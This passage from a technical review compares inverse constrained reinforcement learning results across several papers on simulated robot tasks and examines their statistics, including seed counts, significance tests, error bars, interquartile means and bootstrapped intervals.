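Both teams also trained on imperfect demonstrations, which gives a second comparison under similar conditions. Liu and colleagues made their expert take random actions during recording, and built datasets in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contain a violation. The share of bad steps may be much smaller, because a trajectory needs just one to be counted as containing a violation. If each such trajectory had ten bad steps out of 1,000, the 80% dataset would contain 0.8% bad steps.

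On Half-Cheetah, Liu and colleagues found that violations rose and rewards fell as the share grew. GACL and BC2L were affected most. MECL was the most robust, although its performance dropped sharply when the share reached 80%.

Hugessen and colleagues used the benchmark's Half-Cheetah datasets for MECL, GACL and their own full method:

| Finding | Liu and colleagues | Hugessen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
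| GACL | especially vulnerable | no feasible reward at 20%, 50% or 80% |
| MECL | most robust, with a sharp drop at 80% | violation rate near zero at all three shares |
| Best performer | MECL | their own method on reward, clearly so only at 20% |

The findings that GACL is fragile and that MECL is more robust both held up well. The explanation that MECL's robustness comes from a multiplier did not, because Hugessen and colleagues' method has no multiplier and was at least as robust as MECL. GACL's weakness probably has a more specific cause, such as its logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit on steps that the network classifies as forbidden.

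MECL's near-zero violation rate in the rerun is puzzling, because MECL violated the constraint in 40% of episodes in the benchmark after training on clean Half-Cheetah data, while the rerun used contaminated data. Hugessen and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which with five seeds drops the best and worst runs and averages the other three. This can't explain the whole gap. If those three runs are all near zero, the ordinary mean can be at most about 20%, even if the worst run violates the constraint in every episode.

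One possible explanation is that noisier demonstrations led to a stricter constraint. Liu and colleagues similarly found that adding a moderate amount of random noise to the robots' movements made MECL and BC2L learn stricter constraints and violate them less often, although performance suffered at the highest noise level. The cause could also be chance, or differences in the code version or length of training.

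### Obstacles and human demonstrators

The most recent scores come from Papadopoulos and Vouros, who used the 2021 method and VICRL as baselines for SafeQIL. They based both baselines on the official code but changed almost everything else. They used four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. In PointCircle2 the only danger is a boundary, as in the benchmark's robot tasks. In PointGoal1 the robot must get past several obstacles, and in CarButton1 and CarPush2 a simulated car must also press buttons or push an object. A person recorded 40 demonstrations per task by controlling the robots with a keyboard.

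They tried three published configurations of the 2021 method and nine of VICRL on PointGoal1. They ran the 2021 method with its own best configuration (A) and with VICRL's best (B), because A trains for relatively few steps. On the other tasks they tuned only the strength of the regularizer. Each cell below gives the reward and then the cost per episode, averaged over three seeds.

| Task | PPO alone, A | 2021 method, A | PPO alone, B | 2021 method, B | VICRL, B | Human |
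|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 23.6 / 61.0 | 23.2 / 62.6 | 26.7 / 57.2 | −0.5 / 42.8 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 11.4 / 0 |
| PointCircle2 | 43.2 / 250.4 | 28.4 / 177.9 | 32.6 / 408.7 | 8.2 / 34.1 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 24.3 / 0 |
| CarButton1 | 11.7 / 460.5 | 0.3 / 222.0 | 11.7 / 431.8 | −15.8 / 145.9 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 14.1 / 0 |
| CarPush2 | 0.4 / 316.5 | 0.0 / 203.1 | 0.7 / 238.6 | 1.2 / 178.8 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 7.5 / 0 |

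The figures for CarPush2 follow the paper's appendix. Its main text gives the costs of the two configurations the other way round.

Papadopoulos and Vouros measure improvement against SAC without constraints, because SafeQIL is built on SAC. With configuration A, the 2021 method's cost on PointGoal1 was 27% higher than that of SAC. But the method trains with PPO, so PPO is the fairer baseline, and the difference from PPO is only 3%. The learned constraint apparently had almost no effect, which is a failure, but it didn't make the agent much less safe.

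Both methods did best on PointCircle2, whose constraint most resembles the ones in the earlier papers. With configuration B, the 2021 method cut the cost by 92% compared with PPO alone, but earned only a third of the human's reward. VICRL cut the cost by 99% and earned slightly more than the human. On the other tasks, the methods either left the cost high or lowered it by not doing the task. VICRL had by far the lowest cost of the three on CarButton1, but its reward was −14.1, so it was clearly not pressing the correct buttons.

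These results count against the claim that the 2021 method can learn arbitrary constraints in practice. They aren't decisive, because the human demonstrations break the method's assumption that the expert is near-optimal and gives up reward only to respect a constraint. On CarPush2, the human earned 7.5 while no unconstrained learner earned more than 1.5. The human was more skilled and wasn't giving up any reward. The constraint network would then classify everything the learner did differently as a violation, including its clumsy attempts to push the object.

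Like SafeQIL, these baselines didn't improve with more human data. With up to eight times as many demonstrations on PointGoal1 and CarPush2, the 2021 method and VICRL often became more erratic and sometimes failed to perform the task at all. Papadopoulos and Vouros again suspect that the demonstrator's habits changed, so the methods had to fit one constraint to inconsistent behaviour. The benchmark's simulated experts don't have this problem. One could separate the effects of obstacles and human demonstrators by training an expert policy on the same four tasks with the true cost and repeating the comparison.

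Some newer tests use a different kind of constraint. In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) learn rules about the order of events, such as keeping a peg in contact with a surface while inserting it into a hole. They replace the constraint network with a search over logical formulas and train the policy with a multiplier and SAC. In each round, they search for a constraint that penalizes all the earlier policies, as in the methods that keep old policies. They report fewer violations than with existing constraint-learning methods on four simulated tasks.

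A poor score for an older method on such a task would be weak evidence of unstable training. Suppose a robot may enter a room only after it has visited a charging station. The same action from the same position is then allowed or forbidden depending on where the robot has been. A network that scores each step separately can't represent this rule unless the state records the earlier visit, however well its training converges. Anwar and colleagues had explicitly excluded such constraints.

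### Claims that later teams left alone

The transfer result is the most important claim that none of these papers retested. It was the only experiment in which the maximum-entropy method beat GC. Liu and colleagues, Hugessen and colleagues, and Papadopoulos and Vouros did not move a learned constraint to a different robot. Yue and colleagues tested transfer, but between versions of the same environment, and to compare explicit constraints with reward corrections. GACL performed about as well as MECL on the original two robots, so the choice between the two methods depends heavily on an experiment with two new robots and five seeds.

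The later results also don't show whether the importance weights or the early-stopping rule contributes anything. None of these later teams repeated the original ablation, so their scores measure only the 2021 method as a whole.

VICRL's robot scores also come only from the team that designed it. Papadopoulos and Vouros's results partly support its reputation for low violation rates, since VICRL had a lower cost than either configuration of the 2021 method on three of their four tasks. However, it failed to do the task on two of those three.

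Yue and colleagues and the Duckietown experimenters both used versions of Hugessen and colleagues' method, but neither compared it with MECL. So the claim that it outperforms MECL still rests on Hugessen and colleagues' own experiments.

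## Whether differences between methods exceed the variation between seeds

Chance could explain some of the disagreements between teams. If a method fails on some seeds and not on others, five runs in one laboratory may look much better than five in another, and that alone can reverse a ranking. Ruling this out requires a difference between methods that is large compared with the variation between runs of the same method. ICRL papers usually report few runs, and they describe the spread in different ways.

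| Work | Seeds | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues, 2021 | 10 on Half-Cheetah and Ant; 5 on the small grid, in the transfer test and in the ablation | standard error |
| Liu and colleagues, 2022 | 5 on the robots; 3 on the highway | described as standard deviation |
| Hugessen and colleagues, 2024 | 5 | bootstrapped 95% intervals |
| Cho and colleagues, 2025 | 10 on navigation; 5 on wiping and on peg insertion | metrics computed over all trajectories |
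| Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026 | 3 | standard deviation |

Kim et al. and Yue et al. also used three seeds on their robot tasks. Some researchers use more seeds where results vary more. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), which trains policies under constraints but does not infer those constraints from an expert, uses three seeds on its easy driving task, five on the medium one and ten on the hard one.

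The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of seeds, so with ten seeds, a band of one standard error is 3.2 times narrower than a band of one standard deviation. Neither band is a 95% confidence interval. If results are normally distributed, a 95% interval extends 2.8 standard errors to each side of the mean with five seeds and 4.3 with three.

In Papadopoulos and Vouros's tests on PointGoal1, the 2021 method had a cost of 42.8 ± 35.4 with configuration B, so the 95% interval runs from below zero to about 131. SafeQIL's cost was lower, at 34.2 ± 2.7, but three runs of each method can't show that SafeQIL is safer. The difference between SafeQIL and unconstrained SAC (49.2 ± 2.2) is much clearer because both spreads are small.

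### Comparing episodes instead of training runs

Liu and colleagues tested whether each method differs significantly from VICRL. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired results by size and checks whether positive or negative differences dominate. For each seed, they compared 100 episodes from the method's trained model with 100 from VICRL's. They then averaged the p-values over the seeds.

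A significance test over evaluation episodes can show that two trained policies differ, but not that retraining would give the same ranking. Suppose two methods are identical, and each run has an even chance of producing a policy that always violates the constraint or one that never does. Half of all pairs of runs will then differ completely, and 100 episodes will show the difference with a p-value near zero. Testing more episodes doesn't help, because the number of training runs stays the same.

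Averaging the p-values is also a problem because a two-sided p-value doesn't show which method did better. If one method clearly wins on three seeds and the other clearly wins on two, the average p-value is still close to zero.

This seems to matter in practice. On Half-Cheetah, VICRL's violation rate was 0% and MECL's was 40%, with an average p-value of 1.52 × 10<sup>−23</sup>. This is the smallest value the usual normal approximation can give for 100 pairs of yes-or-no outcomes, and it occurs only when one model violates the constraint in every episode and the other never does. Every test in the average must therefore have had this result.

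A likely explanation is that two of the five MECL runs always violated the constraint and three never did. In those three, MECL and VICRL had identical outcomes, so the test had no differences to rank and probably produced no p-value to average.

BC2L's result fits the same explanation. Its violation rate was higher than MECL's, at 47%, but its average p-value was only 0.079. If two models differ in a single episode, the test gives 0.317, and a quarter of that is 0.079. One such test averaged with three near zero would produce the reported figure, with the fifth again missing. (The benchmark's main score table marks this difference as significant at the 5% level, although 0.079 is above the threshold.)

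If this reconstruction is right, two of five MECL runs failed on Half-Cheetah and none of five VICRL runs did. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.44, meaning that if both methods were equally likely to fail, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 44% of the time.

### What the benchmark's error bars measure

The benchmark's violation rates come with plus-or-minus values that Liu and colleagues call standard deviations, but these look more like variances. An outcome recorded as 1 with probability v and as 0 otherwise has a variance of v(1 − v), and its standard deviation is the square root of that.

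| Task and method | Violation rate v | Reported ± | v(1 − v) | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, MECL | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Biased Pendulum, MECL | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Walker, VICRL | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Swimmer, VICRL | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Highway speed limit, BC2L | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.47 |

Twelve of the robot results have a violation rate v strictly between 0 and 1, and in all twelve the reported value is within 0.03 of v(1 − v). If these values were standard deviations between seeds, they could lie anywhere from zero to roughly √(v(1 − v)), so twelve close matches would be a strange coincidence.

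The highway values are lower, at about two-thirds to three-quarters of v(1 − v). That could happen if the code computed the variance across the three seeds for each test episode and then averaged over episodes. If all three runs had the same violation rate, the expected result would be two-thirds of v(1 − v). But this can't explain two of the robot values, which are clearly above v(1 − v).

The pattern is only an observation, and confirming it would require checking the evaluation code. But if the values are variances, the error bar for MECL on Half-Cheetah should be 49 percentage points, not 24.

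### A worked comparison

The feasible rewards on Half-Cheetah were 3,806 ± 512 for VICRL and 3,025 ± 1,365 for MECL. If these are standard deviations over five seeds, the difference divided by its standard error is

$$t = \frac{3806 - 3025}{\sqrt{(512^2 + 1365^2)/5}} \approx 1.2 .$$

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.28, compared with 0.041 in the benchmark's test on episodes. The 95% interval for VICRL's advantage runs from about −880 to 2,440, so MECL could be the better method.

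The number of seeds needed to detect a difference of this size follows from the same figures. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, each method needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,(512^2 + 1365^2)}{781^2} \approx 27.3$$

seeds, or 28 in whole runs. With five seeds, the chance is only about one in six. Liu and colleagues report 2 to 4 hours of training per seed on the robot tasks, so 28 seeds for each of two methods would take 112 to 224 hours, compared with 20 to 40 for five. The calculation treats the observed difference as the true one. If the true difference were half as large, each method would need about 110 seeds.

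The same calculation separates the benchmark's larger differences from its weaker ones:

| Difference in feasible reward | Size | t | p-value over seeds | Benchmark's average p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, VICRL above MECL | 781 | 1.2 | 0.28 | 0.041 |
| Ant, VICRL above MECL | 5,124 | 4.1 | 0.007 | 0.00000004 |
| Biased Pendulum, VICRL above BC2L | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.0005 |
| Walker, MECL above VICRL | 33 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
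| Swimmer, GACL above VICRL | 387 | 4.0 | 0.004 | 0.0003 |

VICRL's lead over MECL on Ant and GACL's lead over VICRL on Swimmer are large relative to the variation between seeds, but the other three differences aren't. BC2L's surprising lead over MECL on Ant is also fairly large relative to that variation (t = 3.2, p ≈ 0.015), though a comparison picked as the most striking of many needs a stricter threshold than 5%.

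These p-values may be too high. On the highway tasks, the reported spreads in reward for BC2L, MECL and VICRL all lie between 10.4 and 11.8. Standard deviations estimated from three seeds would normally differ much more, so these figures probably include variation between episodes. If the robot figures also include it, the true spread between seeds is smaller than reported, and some of the weaker differences could be real.

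### Interquartile means and bootstrapped intervals

Hugessen and colleagues follow Agarwal and colleagues' 2021 paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, which recommends ways to compare methods with few runs. They include the interquartile mean because it is less sensitive to a single extreme run than the ordinary mean and uses more of the data than the median.

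Ignoring extreme runs can hide safety failures. Five seeds on each of five tasks give 25 results, and the interquartile mean drops the six highest and six lowest. If a method violated the constraint in every episode on Biased Pendulum and never on the other four tasks, its interquartile mean and median violation rates would both be 0%. Only the ordinary mean, at 20%, would show the failure. Hugessen and colleagues also report the ordinary mean and results for each task, which guards against this.

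The intervals come from bootstrapping, which estimates how much a result would vary if someone repeated the experiment:

1. For each task, draw five runs at random from the five that exist, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute the summary statistic from this new set.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

Bootstrapping doesn't assume a normal distribution, which suits results that split into successes and failures. But it only resamples the existing runs. If none of the five runs failed, no resampled set contains a failure, and the interval for the failure rate is 0% to 0%. Yet five runs without a failure are compatible at the 95% level with a failure probability as high as 45% per run. Ten runs without a failure would lower that limit to 26%.

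The intervals also tend to be too narrow when there are few runs. For the mean of five normally distributed results, a bootstrapped interval is typically over a third narrower than the standard t interval. This affects the single-task results of Hugessen and colleagues more than their totals, which draw on 25 runs. Wider intervals might overlap on some of the three tasks where their method clearly earned more than MECL.

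### Which policy the score describes

When training oscillates, the score also depends on when researchers measure it. In the five-round cycle of the shortcut example, where one policy in five always violates the constraint, three ways of reporting the same runs give different results:

| Reported policy | Average violation rate | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| The last one | 20% | 40 percentage points |
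| Average of the last ten rounds | 20% | 0 |
| The best of the last ten rounds | 0% | 0 |

Averaging each run over rounds removes the spread between seeds, but every run is still as unstable as before. A small error bar can therefore mean either that training was stable or that the average covered whole cycles. Reporting the spread between rounds within each run, as well as the spread between runs, would distinguish the two.

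Each score in Hugessen and colleagues' results averages 50 test episodes from about ten policies in the last 1% of training, with one constraint update between each policy and the next. This averaging smooths out swings that last a few constraint updates, but not slower ones. Someone who deploys only the final policy could see better or worse performance than the average.

Choosing the best policy by its true violation rate is misleading because the algorithm doesn't have access to the true constraint, and because the lowest of many noisy measurements is usually too low. Suppose 30 saved policies all have a true violation rate of 10%, and researchers test each one for 50 episodes. The lowest measured rate will be about 2.5% on average. Testing the chosen policy again on new episodes removes this bias.

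Cho and colleagues select a constraint without using the true one. They note that a limited number of rounds and "adversarial instability" often lead to a poor final constraint, so they compare the policies from all rounds with the expert. For each state in the demonstrations, they measure the distance between the policy's action and the expert's, then keep the constraint whose policy has the smallest average error. This rule is fair because it needs only the demonstrations, but it checks the policy only in states the expert visited, so it may miss a policy that behaves badly elsewhere.

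### Separating the constraint from the policy

The seed affects both the constraint network and the policy, so even a reliable estimate of the spread between seeds doesn't identify its source. Policy training can vary widely without any learned constraint. In Papadopoulos and Vouros's tests on PointCircle2, plain PPO with configuration A had a cost of 250 ± 218 over three seeds. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* reports that even runs with identical settings can diverge substantially on its FormulaOne racing tasks.

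One way to separate variation due to the learned constraint from variation due to policy training is to run the full method K times, freeze each of the K learned constraints, and train M new policies from scratch under each one. The M policies under the same constraint differ only because of policy training. If all of them fail under some constraints and all succeed under others, the constraints are responsible. If some succeed and some fail under every constraint, the problem is policy training. If new policies succeed under a constraint whose original policy failed, the constraint was probably good enough, and the alternating updates had prevented the original policy from converging.

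The variances can be estimated separately. Let s²<sub>within</sub> be the variance between policies trained under the same constraint, averaged over constraints, and let s²<sub>between</sub> be the variance of the K averages. The variance due to the constraints themselves is then approximately

$$\sigma^2_{\text{constraint}} \approx s^2_{\text{between}} - \frac{s^2_{\text{within}}}{M} .$$

The subtraction is necessary because the K averages would differ somewhat even if all the constraints were identical. With enough test episodes per policy, the variance of the method's overall average is

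$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{constraint}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{policy}}}{KM} .$$

Training more policies under each constraint reduces only the variance that comes from policy training. If the variance between constraints and the variance between policies trained under the same constraint are both 0.08, the variance of the mean is 0.020 with five constraints and four policies each, and 0.012 with ten constraints and two policies each. Both designs train 20 new policies, but the second needs twice as many runs of the full method. Training several policies under the true constraint as well would show how much variation comes from the policy solver alone.

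Two existing experiments come close to this design. Anwar and colleagues don't state whether the five seeds in their transfer experiment shared one learned constraint. If they did, the error bands reflect only the variation from policy training, and the successful transfer is evidence about only that constraint.

Cho and colleagues reused each learned constraint in several new environments. On navigation, they trained one policy for every combination of ten constraints and ten environments, and recorded 1,000 trajectories from each policy. All 100,000 trajectories therefore come from only ten constraints. With one policy per combination, they can't tell whether a bad result came from an unlucky training run or from a constraint that doesn't suit the environment. Training a second policy for each combination would separate the two causes.

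They also used a check that needs no additional training. For some example constraints, they kept only trajectories that obeyed the learned constraint and counted how many broke the true one. Any remaining violations must come from errors in the learned constraint, because the policy obeyed it. On peg insertion in new environments, the violation rate was 63.3% over all trajectories and 11.2% in the filtered example. The policy solver therefore seems to have caused many of the violations, although the two figures don't cover the same set of constraints.

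One can also compare the learned functions directly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) does this for rewards inferred from the choices of 52 people. Its main method's accuracy in predicting choices varied by at most 0.005 across three seeds, but the rewards learned with two of those seeds had a correlation of only 0.798. For ICRL, one could run the constraint networks from different seeds on the same set of states and measure how often they classify a state the same way, as forbidden or allowed. The set should include states that neither the expert nor the final policies visited, since networks that match on visited states may still differ on these.
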